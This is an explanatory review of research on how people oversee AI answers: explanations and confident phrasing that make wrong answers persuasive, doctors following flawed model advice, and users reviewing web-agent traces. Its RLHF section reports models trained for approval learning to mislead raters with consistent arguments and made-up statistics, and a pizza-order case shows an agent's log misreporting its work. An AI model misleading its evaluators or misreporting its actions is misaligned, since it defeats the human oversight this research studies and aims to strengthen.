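When answers came without an explanation, people agreed with the wrong ones more often than the correct ones. The researchers had chosen questions that most people in a pilot got wrong, so the wrong answers sounded more plausible. Adding an explanation raised agreement with both correct and wrong answers.

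It also made the response seem better justified, whether the answer was right or wrong. On a seven-point scale, people rated the justification for a bare answer at 2.58 when it was right and 2.81 when it was wrong. With an explanation, the ratings were 5.52 and 5.51, so wrong answers seemed as well justified as right ones. Explanations also made people less likely to ask more. When Theta was wrong, 65% of people who saw only the answer wrote a follow-up question, compared with 28% of those who also saw an explanation. This may be the more worrying result for someone supervising an agent, because a follow-up question is one of the few available checks that take little effort.

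Still, explanations slightly raised people's total accuracy in this experiment, from 44.5% to 47.7%, because they increased agreement with right answers by 11 points and with wrong ones by less than 5. The gain would be larger with a system that is right more than half the time. But explanations also led people to accept more wrong answers, which a human in the loop is there to catch.

Sources, by contrast, lowered agreement with wrong answers by ten points when there was no explanation, even though 189 of the 308 participants never clicked on one. When Theta was wrong, people answered correctly 37% of the time if they clicked on a source and 24% if they didn't, although people who click may be more careful anyway. The sources in this experiment were real and relevant, which is not guaranteed in practice. A good source, like the airline's confirmation, is useful because the model did not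 write it.

Readers are also less likely to accept a wrong answer when its explanation contradicts itself, though they still accept it most of the time. Asked whether more than two-thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil, Theta answered "yes", then gave figures of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, or about half. Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers had a contradiction like this. People agreed with Theta 69.7% of the time when they saw one of those three, compared with 83.3% when the explanation for a wrong answer was consistent. In the fact-checking experiment, people who saw through a wrong explanation also did so most often because it undermined its own verdict.

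### Length and confident phrases

An explanation can raise trust because it contains good reasons or merely because it is there. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, tested this by varying the length of explanations. Across their experiments, 301 people read answers from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a version of GPT-4o, and estimated the probability that each answer was correct. The researchers compared these estimates with the model's internal confidence, which users normally don't see and which the researchers calculated from the probabilities the model assigns to possible outputs.

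To measure how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, they used a statistic called the area under the curve, or AUC:

AUC = (1 / (N₁ × N₀)) × Σᵢ Σⱼ I(Cᵢ > Cⱼ)

Here N₁ is the number of right answers and N₀ the number of wrong ones. Cᵢ is the confidence in right answer i, and Cⱼ the confidence in wrong answer j. As before, I(...) is 1 when its condition holds. The formula gives the share of all possible pairs of one right and one wrong answer in which the right one got more confidence. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect judgement gives 1.

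The models' internal confidence scored between 0.75 and 0.78, while people who read the models' ordinary explanations scored between 0.59 and 0.60, only a little better than guessing. The explanations therefore gave readers very little of the models' usable information about which answers were unreliable. On the multiple-choice questions, people also generally overestimated the models' accuracy.

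The researchers then asked the models for long explanations, short explanations, and bare statements such as "I am sure that the answer is [A]". For GPT-3.5, the long explanations had a median of 115 words and the short ones 34, while the bare statements had about nine. People were more confident in answers with short explanations than in bare statements, and most confident in answers with long ones. But the extra length did not appear to help them tell correct answers from incorrect ones. Their AUC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with bare statements, and the researchers' analysis found moderate evidence of no real difference between the two.

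These participants mostly lacked the knowledge to check the answers. When they overruled the model on a multiple-choice question, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of the same questions. The three models, all now old, got only 50% to 63% of answers right because the researchers had picked questions to cover the full range of model confidence. Someone reading a plan for their own trip knows what they asked for, so a longer plan may include a detail that exposes an error. The results apply better to the parts of a plan that the user can't assess, such as why the agent chose one software tool over another.

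Readers respond even more strongly to statements of confidence. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), people relied on an answer 4% of the time when it began with "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 68% with "I'm fairly sure it's" and 96% with "I am certain it's". In *I'm Not Sure, But* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024), 404 people answered medical questions with a fictional search engine. First-person expressions of doubt from the search engine made them less confident in it and less inclined to agree with it.

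People do pay attention to uncertainty when a model expresses it, but whether this helps depends on whether the doubt appears in the right places. Steyvers and colleagues tested this by reanalysing their data, keeping only the responses whose wording matched the model's internal confidence, with "I am not sure" for low confidence and "I am sure" for high. Among these responses, people's confidence was closer to the models' real accuracy, and their AUC improved. This was a simulation using existing answers, not a test of a working product, but it suggests that uniformly assured wording is part of the problem. If an agent reports a guessed departure time in the same tone as a confirmed one, the user can't tell from the wording which time is a guess.

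### Training on human approval

Language models may have learned some of this persuasive style from people's ratings. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers collect human judgements of a model's answers and train a second model, the reward model, to predict those judgements. They then adjust the language model so that its answers score higher with the reward model. This process rewards answers that people are predicted to approve of, although the developers want correct ones.

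Suppose raters approve 90% of right answers and 50% of wrong ones, and a model gets 60 of 100 questions right. It receives 74 approvals, 54 for right answers and 20 for wrong ones. If it learns to get ten more questions right, it receives 63 + 15 = 78. If it instead learns no new facts but makes its wrong answers convincing enough for raters to approve 80% of them, it receives 54 + 32 = 86. This can happen without anyone intending it, because training favours whatever raises the score, and persuasion may be easier to learn than the subject.

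Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) reported in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* that this happened in practice. They trained one small model to answer questions about long stories and another to write programs. For the stories, they tried two reward models, one based on human ratings of such arguments and one on general preferences between chatbots. For the programs, they used an automatic reward designed to imitate how people test code. Thirty-five experienced readers and 10 students with programming experience judged answers from before and after the training, with three minutes per story question and ten per program. In the table, false acceptances are the share of wrong answers that the evaluators judged correct, counting only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training.

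| Task and reward | False acceptances before | False acceptances after | Change in overall approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, ratings of arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% | +6.0 points |
| Stories, general preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% | +9.4 points |
| Programs | 29.6% | 47.9% | +14.3 points |

Approval rose in all three cases while correctness barely improved. Evaluators used the full three minutes on the stories both times and spent slightly longer on the programs after the model was trained, so they hadn't become lazier. Wen and colleagues found that before training, the model sometimes began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other, which evaluators noticed. Afterwards, its arguments for wrong answers were more consistent, and its invented evidence, including made-up statistics, was more convincing. Training had removed the self-contradictions that people in the other experiments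 used to catch wrong explanations.

This result is widely cited, but it now faces a serious challenge. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found that the reward models for the story questions were never given the story. These models scored each argument using only the question, the two possible answers and the argument itself, so they could not reward accuracy. The language model was given only the beginning of each story, and Chandna and colleagues estimate that 86% to 88% of these shortened stories did not contain enough information to answer the question. When they ran the training themselves, the resulting model gave the same answer letter about 98% of the time and made up reasons for it.

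They then repeated the training for the general-preference case with a newer model, step-by-step reasoning and the full stories. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas the original training had produced no gain. When they kept the newer model but cut the stories again, accuracy stayed close to chance, although it no longer fell as the reward rose. The missing text evidently mattered a lot, and the choice of model and prompt also had an effect.

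According to the critique, the original researchers replied that they had limited the information on purpose, because real evaluators also judge without seeing everything. Chandna and colleagues object that the original paper never mentions this. But they reran only one of the three cases and did not repeat the human evaluation, so they haven't shown how often people would accept wrong answers from the corrected model. In the programming case, they found that about a third of the problem descriptions had been cut off, but they did not retrain that model.

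The critique makes it hard to use the original figures to estimate what ordinary training does. It also clarifies that the danger arises when neither the model nor its judge has the information needed to establish the truth. In that situation the model learned to persuade, whereas with the full stories it learned to be right. This is consistent with Wen and colleagues' own comparison, in which the wrong answers of models trained on actual correctness misled people far less often. On this account, the risk for agents depends on what the rater can see. If a rater reads only "Your trip is booked, with an evening flight back on Thursday" and doesn't open the airline's confirmation, a true report and a false one will get the same score.

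Chandna and colleagues accept that training for approval creates an incentive to mislead, and they say this has happened in production systems that learned from users' feedback. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) offers separate evidence. After RLHF, more than 80% of a model's responses got the top satisfaction rating, which the paper reports as a 48% increase over the baseline. On the Marketplace benchmark, the model also produced more empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims and paltering (misleading people with literally true statements). But these results measure the wording, not whether anyone believed it, so they don't replace the missing human study.

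### When good writing is evidence

People have some reason to trust fluent text. Models that write better also tend to know more, and a garbled plan is a good reason to doubt the agent that wrote it. In Kim and colleagues' materials, three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contained contradictions, compared with none of the 12 for right answers. A reader who rejected every answer with a contradictory explanation would have rejected only wrong answers.

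Better models have not always given truer answers. *TruthfulQA* (2021) tested language models on 817 questions, many of which invite popular misconceptions, and found that larger models were less truthful. The best model was truthful on 58% of the questions, compared with 94% for people, and 42% of its answers were both informative and false. These results are old, and the questions targeted a particular weakness. Today it is usually fair to expect more correct answers from a stronger model.

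But that only helps someone choose between agents. A person reviewing one agent's plans needs to know which are wrong. Suppose two hypothetical agents each write 100 plans, and a user accepts every plan that reads well and rejects the rest.

| | Older agent | Newer agent |
|---|---|---|
| Right plans | 60 | 90 |
| Right plans that read well | 54 | 90 |
| Wrong plans | 40 | 10 |
| Wrong plans that read well | 10 | 10 |
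| Accepted plans that are right | 84% | 90% |
| Wrong plans that the user accepts | 25% | 100% |

With the older agent, a plan picked at random has a 60% chance of being right and one that reads well has an 84% chance, so good writing is evidence that a plan is right. The newer agent's plans have a 90% chance of being right, but they all read well, so the wording doesn't help the user spot the wrong ones. This user gets more correct plans than before and is right to trust the newer agent more on average. But they let through every wrong plan, whereas with the older agent they stopped 30 out of 40.

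How much the cue tells the reader depends on a ratio:

P(reads well | right) / P(reads well | wrong)

Multiplying the odds that a plan is right by this ratio gives the odds that a plan that reads well is right. For the older agent the ratio is 0.90 / 0.25 = 3.6, which turns odds of 60 to 40 into 54 to 10. For the newer agent the ratio is 1, so the odds stay the same. The ratio doesn't depend on accuracy, so an agent can become more reliable while its wording becomes useless for finding its remaining errors.

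In Kim and colleagues' materials, all 12 of ChatGPT's explanations for right answers were consistent, as were nine of the 12 for wrong answers. An explanation was therefore about 1.33 times as likely to be consistent when the answer was right (1 / 0.75). At that ratio, if a model is right half the time, a consistent explanation raises the chance of a right answer from 50% to only 57%. The sample is tiny, and the researchers asked ChatGPT to argue for the wrong answers rather than waiting for it to make mistakes. Still, it shows why users can learn more from a contradiction, which is good evidence that something is wrong, than from a consistent explanation, which is only weak evidence that the answer is right.

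## Doctors given wrong advice by a language model

Most of the people in those experiments knew little about the questions they were judging, whereas doctors have years of training in judging diagnoses. Researchers can also give some doctors advice with known errors and compare their diagnoses with those of doctors who received good advice. Even doctors who have taken a course on the weaknesses of language models follow some of the wrong advice.

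### A trial with planted errors

In the summer of 2025, a team led by Ihsan Ayyub Qazi of Lahore University of Management Sciences ran a randomized trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan, reported in the preprint *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. All had completed 20 hours of training in what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate output critically.

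Half of the physicians could see GPT-4o's unmodified recommendations for all six cases. For the other half, the researchers put deliberate errors into the recommendations for three of the six. They wanted the errors to be subtle but clinically significant, and identifiable by trained doctors, according to the registration reproduced in MedPath's *Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*. Physicians didn't have to read the recommendations and could also use conventional diagnostic resources. About 70% of participants in both groups chose to consult ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's summary of the trial, *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

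For each case, physicians named three possible diagnoses, the findings for and against each, the most likely diagnosis and up to three next steps. Three other physicians scored the responses without knowing which group each came from. The best answer for the most likely diagnosis earned 18 points and a reasonable alternative earned nine, while the other items earned at most one point each. *Trust or Verify?* (AEA RCT Registry, 2025), the team's earlier plan, gave only two points for the best diagnosis. The later weighting makes the overall score depend much more on whether the physician chose the right diagnosis.

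| | Unmodified advice | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 points (−19.7 to −8.3) |
| Most likely diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 points (−26.6 to −10.0) |

These averages include the three cases without planted errors. If both groups did equally well on those, the flawed advice lowered the reasoning score by an average of about 28 points in the cases where it appeared. Some physicians never consulted ChatGPT, so the effect on those who read the advice was probably larger.

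But the trial had no group that worked without ChatGPT, so the difference combines the harm from bad advice with the loss of good advice, as in the mammogram experiment. We can't tell whether the physicians with flawed advice would have done better alone. Even after 20 hours of training, physicians were vulnerable to errors that they should have been able to recognise. The trial had no untrained group, so it doesn't show how much the training helped.

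### Gains from right advice, losses from wrong advice

In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) tested 46 physicians from 21 countries who worked in dermatology. Each physician answered 16 multiple-choice questions, first alone and then with CORA, a system that searches medical guidelines and a textbook and gives an answer with citations. Recording the physicians' first answers let the researchers separate the benefit of the advice from the harm. CORA's answers came from Llama-4 Scout, an openly available language model, which made the errors itself rather than having them planted by the researchers. Physicians rated whether each cited passage supported CORA's answer, then kept or changed their own.

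Over 736 decisions, physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right ones to wrong ones.

| Physician's first answer | CORA was right (644) | CORA was wrong (92) |
|---|---|---|
| Right (521) | 473 decisions, of which 6 became wrong | 48 decisions, of which 17 became wrong |
| Wrong (215) | 171 decisions, of which 110 became right | 44 decisions, of which none became right |

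Physicians adopted CORA's answer 64% of the time when it was right and they were wrong, but they also gave up their own correct answer 35% of the time when CORA was wrong.

The physicians also stayed with a wrong answer in 61 cases where CORA had the right one, and they lost more than three times as many correct answers this way as by following wrong advice. If they had copied CORA every time, they would have scored 87.5%, compared with the 82.6% they achieved by using their judgement. If they had followed all of its right advice and none of its wrong advice, they would have scored 94%.

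No group in this study reconsidered the questions without CORA, so second thoughts may account for some of the changes. They probably don't explain most of the corrections, because all 110 happened when CORA was right, and physicians corrected none of the 44 wrong answers for which CORA was also wrong.

The citations seem to have influenced which advice physicians accepted. When CORA was right and the physicians were wrong, they adopted its answer in 93 of 121 cases if they thought at least one citation supported it, but in 17 of 50 if they thought none did. When CORA was wrong and the physicians were right, they kept their own answer in 8 of 23 cases if they thought at least one citation supported CORA's answer, but in 23 of 25 if they thought none did.

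Physicians had some reason to trust a supportive citation. Three physicians each rated the citations for 192 of the questions. CORA was right on 93% of the questions where at least two found support for its answer, compared with 66% of the rest. But these figures imply that at least two raters found support for 11 of CORA's 24 wrong answers. Chanda and colleagues point out that a passage can be about the right disease and drug without containing the evidence needed to answer the question.

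The figures for wrong advice rest on only 48 decisions, and the researchers did not vary the quality of the citations. Physicians rated the passages after seeing CORA's answer, so those who found it convincing may have rated its sources more generously, even though they were told to judge the two separately. In Kim and colleagues' experiment with factual questions, adding sources made people less likely to agree with wrong answers. Both findings can be true, because sources may help on average even if a passage that is merely on topic makes a particular wrong answer harder to reject.

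### When wrong advice cancels the benefit

Whether advice helps overall depends on how often it is wrong, how good the doctor is alone and how the doctor responds to it. If the doctor is equally likely to be right whether the advice is right or wrong, the change in accuracy is:

change = (1 − e)(1 − p)a − e × p × s

Here e is the share of advice that is wrong, p is the doctor's accuracy without advice, a is the share of their own errors that the doctor corrects when the advice is right, and s is the share of their right answers that they give up when it is wrong. The first term is the gain from right advice, and the second is the loss from wrong advice.

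Suppose a doctor sees 1,000 cases and would get 700 of them right without advice. Suppose also that, like the dermatologists, the doctor corrects 64% of wrong answers when the advice is right and abandons 35% of right answers when the advice is wrong.

| Share of advice that is wrong | Errors corrected | New errors | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 192 | 0 | 89% |
| 10% | 173 | 25 | 85% |
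| 20% | 154 | 49 | 80% |
| 30% | 134 | 74 | 76% |
| 44% | 108 | 108 | 70% |
| 50% | 96 | 123 | 67% |

When 10% of the advice is wrong, the doctor's accuracy rises from 70% to 85%, but the doctor misdiagnoses 25 patients they would have diagnosed correctly without it.

Setting the change to zero gives the error rate at which the benefit disappears:

e* = (1 − p)a / [(1 − p)a + p × s]

For this doctor, the break-even rate is about 44%, well above CORA's error rate of 12.5%. The study's actual counts give a slightly higher break-even rate than the simplified formula, about 47%, because CORA and the physicians tended to get the same questions wrong. The physicians' first answers were right 73% of the time when CORA was right but only 52% of the time when it was wrong, so there were fewer right answers for wrong advice to change.

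The break-even rate is much lower for better doctors. A doctor who is right 90% of the time alone and responds to advice in the same way stops benefiting when 17% of the advice is wrong. For a doctor who is right 95% of the time, the figure is 9%, or 16% if that doctor resists wrong advice twice as well. The rate is lower because these doctors make few errors that advice could correct, and wrong advice can change their many right answers. An assistant that clearly helps a trainee could therefore make a specialist less accurate.

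The formula also treats all errors as equally bad. If each new error does three times as much harm as each correction does good, the break-even rate for the doctor in the table falls from 44% to 21%. The formula further assumes that doctors respond in the same way however reliable the advice is. A doctor who noticed that nearly half of the advice was wrong would presumably follow less of it. If errors were very rare, doctors could become complacent and follow more of it.

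### Better estimates but wrong decisions in pathology

Another experiment shows that whether advice seems to help can depend on the measure used. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images of tissue, first alone and then, at least two weeks later, with an estimate from an AI system. The system detected cells in images and was not a language model. About half of its results were highly accurate, and the rest contained substantial errors.

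The researchers counted an estimate as correct if it fell on the same side of 25% as the true value, since direct DNA sequencing needs at least that share of tumour cells. If a pathologist puts a sample above that threshold when it is below, the test may miss a mutation and the patient may get the wrong treatment. In 38 of 560 assessments (about 7%), an expert who had been right without the AI followed it to the wrong side of the threshold, and in 29, an expert who had been wrong followed it to the right side.

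Yet the estimates became more accurate on average. Without time pressure, their mean distance from the true percentage fell from 13.6 points to 11.7. Suppose one sample contains 40% tumour cells. The expert first estimates 35%, the AI estimates 5%, and the expert settles on 20%. Another sample contains 80%. The expert first estimates 45%, the AI estimates 85%, and the expert settles on 65%. The expert's average error falls from 20 points to 17.5, but the estimate for the first sample is now on the wrong side of the threshold.

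In both cases, the invented expert moved halfway towards the AI's estimate. The real experts did much the same on average. The researchers measured reliance as follows:

reliance = |F − I| / (|F − A| + |F − I|)

F is the expert's final estimate, I is their initial estimate and A is the AI's advice. A score of 0 means the expert ignored the advice, and 1 means they adopted it completely. The average score was 0.51. The experts still moved towards the advice when it was poor, but by less.

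The experts had only ten seconds for half of the images in each round. Time pressure did not change how often the AI turned a right decision into a wrong one, which happened in 19 of 280 assessments both with and without the countdown. In these cases, the experts' estimates were off by an average of 27.8 points under time pressure and 19.4 without it, but the evidence for this difference is weak because each average comes from only 19 widely scattered cases. Reliance on the AI also rose from 0.48 to 0.54 under time pressure, a statistically significant difference that may explain the larger errors. A fixed countdown may also affect people differently from a long list of patients, the more usual source of time pressure in a hospital.

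The 7% is a share of all assessments, including those in which the advice was right or the expert was already wrong, so it is not the chance that an expert accepts wrong advice. The comparable figure for the dermatologists is 17 of 736, or 2%, although they gave up 35% of the right answers that CORA contradicted. CORA gave wrong advice less often than the pathology system, so the dermatologists had fewer chances to be misled.

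Some of the pathologists' changes might also have happened without the AI. Estimating tumour cells by eye is imprecise, and an expert who looks at the same image two weeks later may give an estimate on the other side of 25%. A control group that made both estimates without the AI would have shown how often this happens.

### Why expertise and training are not enough

More experienced pathologists relied less on the AI. Rosbach and colleagues divided them into four groups, from under five years of experience to over 15, and reliance fell by about 0.06 with each step up. But the mammogram experiment suggests that it can take a lot of experience to make a difference. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that moderately experienced radiologists were correct 81.3% of the time with right suggestions but only 24.8% with wrong ones, almost as low as the beginners' score.

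An expert who discounts all of a system's advice, rather than only the wrong advice, will be misled less often but will also miss more corrections. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, found that access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve physicians' diagnostic reasoning compared with conventional resources, although GPT-4 did well by itself. The physicians apparently left much useful advice unused.

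Training in AI literacy has a similar limit. It can teach doctors that language models make convincing errors, but a doctor given six recommendations still has to work out which three are wrong. That takes medical knowledge, time and some reason to doubt a particular answer. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, in its discussion of other recent trials, raises the possibility that training may still help doctors benefit from good advice.

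Doctors may also fail to use knowledge that they have. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes research in which physicians deferred more to a model when they saw its recommendation before forming their own judgement. Explanations had a particularly strong effect when they came first. The dermatologists and pathologists had all committed to an answer before they saw any advice. Doctors who open the assistant first might follow more of its errors, even if they give up fewer answers because they have not yet formed any.

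How sure a doctor feels is also an unreliable guide to whether the AI is wrong. The pathologists' average confidence rose from 3.3 to 3.6 on a five-point scale with the AI's help, and they relied on it more when they were more confident in the assisted estimate. Confidence may have made them less critical, or agreeing with the AI may have made them more confident. Either way, pathologists told to check the AI whenever they feel unsure would still miss many of the errors.

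### From written cases to patients

Planting errors lets researchers measure how doctors respond to wrong advice, but the researchers also choose how often the advice is wrong. In the Lahore trial, half of the cases contained a planted error. If the loss was about 28 points per flawed case and a real assistant made such errors in 5% of cases, the average loss would be only about 1.4 points compared with error-free advice. The loss could be greater if doctors became less watchful because errors were rare.

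Planted errors may be easier or harder to catch than errors a model makes by itself. The Lahore team chose errors that trained doctors should recognise, while CORA's natural errors tended to come on questions that the physicians also found difficult. The dermatologists also worked without textbooks or colleagues, which made some of CORA's errors harder to discover than they would be in a clinic.

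Written cases also give every doctor the same facts, whereas in a consultation the doctor has to choose what to ask and examine. A wrong suggestion early on could affect those choices, so that the doctor never collects the evidence against it. On the other hand, written cases leave out later chances to correct a mistake. A real patient may come back with new symptoms, and a test result or a colleague may reveal the error.

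*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomized trial in which a chatbot called PreA assisted some real consultations. A statistical classifier could barely distinguish physicians' notes in the assisted groups from those in the unassisted group, and diagnoses, tests and treatment plans did not differ significantly. The researchers take this as compelling evidence that physicians did not directly adopt the chatbot's content. The comparison is less informative about wrong advice, because notes can look alike on average even if a few physicians copied a serious error. They would also look alike if the chatbot usually suggested what the physicians would have written anyway.

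Older automated advice has led to unnecessary treatment. *Black Box Warning*, an article on language models in infectious disease medicine, cites a study of electrocardiograms that a computer had wrongly labelled as showing atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. Clinicians accepted the wrong diagnosis in a quarter of cases and gave unnecessary drugs to control the heart rhythm or prevent blood clots in 10%. The software gave only a short label, whereas a language model can add explanations and citations.

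## Reading the record of a web-browsing agent's work

The doctors in those trials judged one recommendation per case, but someone reviewing a web-browsing agent's work afterward has to judge a whole series of searches, clicks and choices, mostly from the agent's own descriptions. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, ran three studies of how well people do this, each with 12 participants. People missed many errors with the original trace, the record of the agent's work. A redesigned trace seemed to help them find errors faster, but they did not find more.

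### What a user of Magentic-UI sees

All three studies used Magentic-UI, an open-source research system from Microsoft that Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues describe in *Magentic-UI* (2025). A coordinating agent writes the plan and passes each step to an agent specialised in browsing, coding or handling files. The user can edit the plan directly or ask for changes in a chat box, and nothing runs until they accept the plan.

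While the agent works, half of the screen shows its browser live and the other half lists each action with the reason for it. When the agent finishes a step, the system collapses the actions under a short summary and keeps screenshots for later review. The user can pause the agent, take over the browser and hand it back. At the end, the system shows a final answer, which the user can check by opening the steps or asking questions.

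Some actions need the user's approval first. Developers label each type of action as always, maybe or never irreversible. Uploading a file always requires approval, and scrolling never does. Clicking a button may be irreversible, so a separate language model determines whether the click needs approval.

The plans are short, with a median of two steps on three of the four benchmarks. One example is to find the latest papers on a topic and then put them in a spreadsheet. This plan doesn't specify which results the agent will open or how far down the page it will look, so the user has to do most of the checking after accepting it.

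Mozannar and colleagues also measured how much human help could improve the system, using a language model to play the user. On 162 benchmark questions, the agent got 30.3% right alone and 51.9% right with a simulated user who had access to human-written solution notes, although it asked for help in only 10% of tasks. Good information evidently helps if it reaches the agent. But the simulated user did not have to search a finished trace for a mistake, as real users do.

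### Three tasks at once

The participants in the first study worked for a large technology company and knew about agents, but had never used Magentic-UI. They had the agent do three tasks at the same time: put a Hawaiian pizza from the restaurant TangleTown in an online cart, save all the tuna appetizers from a recipe site to a file, and work out how much a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Participants could change the plan, step in or try again.

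| Outcome of attempt | Pizza | Tuna recipes | Aquarium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 8 | 1 | 2 |
| Acceptable, though not the expected answer | – | 4 | – |
| Wrong | 1 | 5 | 10 |
| Unfinished | 5 | 5 | 1 |

Among completed attempts, the person and the agent together got 1 of 9 wrong on the pizza task, 5 of 10 on the recipes task and 10 of 12 on the aquarium task. These failure rates don't measure how often people overlooked an error, because some noticed one and could not fix it.

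The one failed pizza order is the clearest case of misplaced trust in a trace. The participant had decided to add garlic puffs and fries, which made three items. According to the log, the agent added three items to the cart. The participant believed the log, but the cart in the browser held only two.

This participant checked the agent's work by reading a relevant line in the log, and found the number they expected. But that line was the agent's description of its own work. The cart was better evidence because it was the restaurant's record of the order. It was also nearby, since Magentic-UI displays the browser next to the log. An approval request would not have solved the problem, because it comes before the action and can't show whether the action worked.

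The recipe task usually failed because the agent did not scroll down to the appetizer recipes, although the section's heading was visible. In the aquarium task, the most common problem was that the agent could not find the youth price and estimated it, which happened in six attempts. Three participants noticed, but none of them got the right answer. The research institute Data & Society (2026) argues that effective oversight requires knowledge of the system, observation, control and timely intervention. A trace mainly helps with observation, and these three participants also needed control.

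Participants differed widely in how they checked the agent's work. One went through the code and all the screenshots, while another glanced at results as they appeared. Four examined it only if something in the output looked wrong. This is a sensible way to save time, but it misses plausible errors because they don't look wrong.

Users who noticed a problem did not always check it either. One participant saw that the agent was taking aquarium prices from an unofficial website and said, "I'm just gonna trust it." Mozannar and colleagues, who report a study with nearly the same tasks and many of the same quotations, add that this person felt confident letting several tasks run unattended because the system seemed to have many safeguards, although one of those safeguards was the user's own review.

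### Flowchart, citations and specification

Nine of the 12 participants complained that the plans, text or screenshots were too long, repetitive or hard to connect to what the agent was doing. The researchers therefore designed three shorter displays:

- The **flowchart** shows the main actions as boxes, with arrows for their order.
- The **citation** display is a short text that justifies the answer. Clicking on an underlined phrase opens the screenshots that support it.
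- The **specification** lists the requirements that the answer must meet, with a tick next to each one that the agent has met. Below them it lists the agent's assumptions. For a train fare on a Friday, one requirement would be that the agent searched only for Friday trains. For a museum membership, the agent might assume that the family will bring no guests.

In the second study, 12 people, eight of whom had taken part in the first, judged finished tasks. They could call an output correct or incorrect, or say they had too little information to tell. The researchers accepted this last answer as right for some tasks. Each display had its own three tasks, two with wrong outputs and one with a right one. The full trace was always available.

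| Display | Wrong outputs judged correctly | Right outputs judged correctly | Mean time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 391 seconds |
| Citation | 52% | 83% | 390 seconds |
| Specification | 65% | 100% | 525 seconds |

The percentages for wrong outputs correspond to 9, 12 and 15 of 23 judgements, so the specification's lead over the flowchart is six judgements. That lead may also be partly due to the tasks, which differed between displays. For example, one wrong output in the specification condition was that no gym within 200 metres of Tompkins Square Park, in Manhattan, offered classes before 7 am, which many people would doubt whatever display they were using.

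The specification was also slower to use, and people went back to the full trace eight times when using it, compared with four for the flowchart and two for the citations. Some participants found it confusing because it separated the facts from the order of events. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suggest this difficulty may have made people think harder. If so, making the display easier to use could remove part of the benefit.

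On average, participants liked the specification best and the original trace least. But when the researchers asked eight of them which display would best help them check an answer, the original trace came first because of its detail. People may prefer a short display for everyday use even if they believe a longer one would help them catch more mistakes.

### Why a sensible process convinced people

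Six participants justified accepting a wrong output by saying that the agent's process looked reasonable. One wrote, "I think I could follow a similar process as it did." They were often right about the process, but a reasonable process was weak evidence that the answer was correct.

One task asked for hikes in Yellowstone that were highly rated on TripAdvisor and recommended by at least three people with children. A sensible agent would search for hikes, look up their ratings and read the reviews. The agent in the study named two hikes, only one of which was among the four in the reference answer. A summary such as "check reviews for six hikes" could describe either a careful or a careless reading of the reviews. As with the consistent explanations in the earlier experiments, a reasonable outline is little evidence that an answer is right if wrong answers usually come with one too.

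A user can spot a missing step in an outline. One participant rejected the Yellowstone answer because the agent had no step for checking whether a reviewer had a child. But if the agent had included the step and misread the reviews, the outline would have looked complete.

Supporting evidence similarly reassured people. Some accepted a wrong answer because they could see a screenshot for every criterion they thought of. Others did not open every screenshot when several related to the same point, or believed they had checked thoroughly when they had missed something.

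Hiding the process would create other problems. Participants used it to find errors as well as to excuse them, and they became suspicious when the agent did something they would not have done. One explained that it is useful to know about an early mistake because everything after it becomes unreliable. The citation display made such mistakes harder to trace when it presented the steps in a different order.

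### A checklist linked to the trace

For the third study, the researchers combined the specification with the full trace. Each requirement had a green tick if the agent had met it, a yellow question mark if this was unknown, or a red cross if the evidence contradicted it. Clicking a requirement or assumption took the user to the relevant text and highlighted the relevant part of the screenshot. Users could also open the original website. In a task about the dog genome, for example, the interface showed that the agent had assumed the most common breed. One participant said they would otherwise have had to read a lot of text to discover this.

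The researchers wrote the annotations by hand and followed the agent's account even where it was false. If the trace wrongly listed a requirement as met, the interface showed a green tick. In the pizza case, the user would presumably have seen a tick next to "three items in the cart". An automated version could compare the agent's claims with the web pages, but it could also add its own mistakes.

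Twelve new participants each judged eight outputs, four with the new interface and four with a recreation of the original one. The outputs came from real runs with GPT-5, and half of them were wrong. The researchers balanced the order of the interfaces and tasks. Participants had about five minutes per task and rated their confidence from 1 to 7.

| | Original trace | New interface | Hedges' g (95% confidence interval) |
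|---|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements, all outputs | 72.9% | 77.1% | 0.18 (−0.52 to 0.94) |
| Time taken when people found the error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds | −0.65 (−1.54 to 0.12) |
| Confidence when people found the error | 3.54 | 4.23 | 0.37 (−0.41 to 1.23) |
| Confidence when people missed the error | 3.64 | 4.82 | 0.85 (0.01 to 1.88) |
| Confidence when people accepted a right output | 5.05 | 4.71 | −0.23 (−0.84 to 0.35) |

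Hedges' g expresses the difference between two averages in standard deviations, which measure how widely the individual results are spread. This makes it possible to compare effects on seconds with effects on confidence ratings. For two separate groups of answers, the usual formula is:

g = [1 − 3 / (4(n₁ + n₂) − 9)] × (M₂ − M₁) / SD

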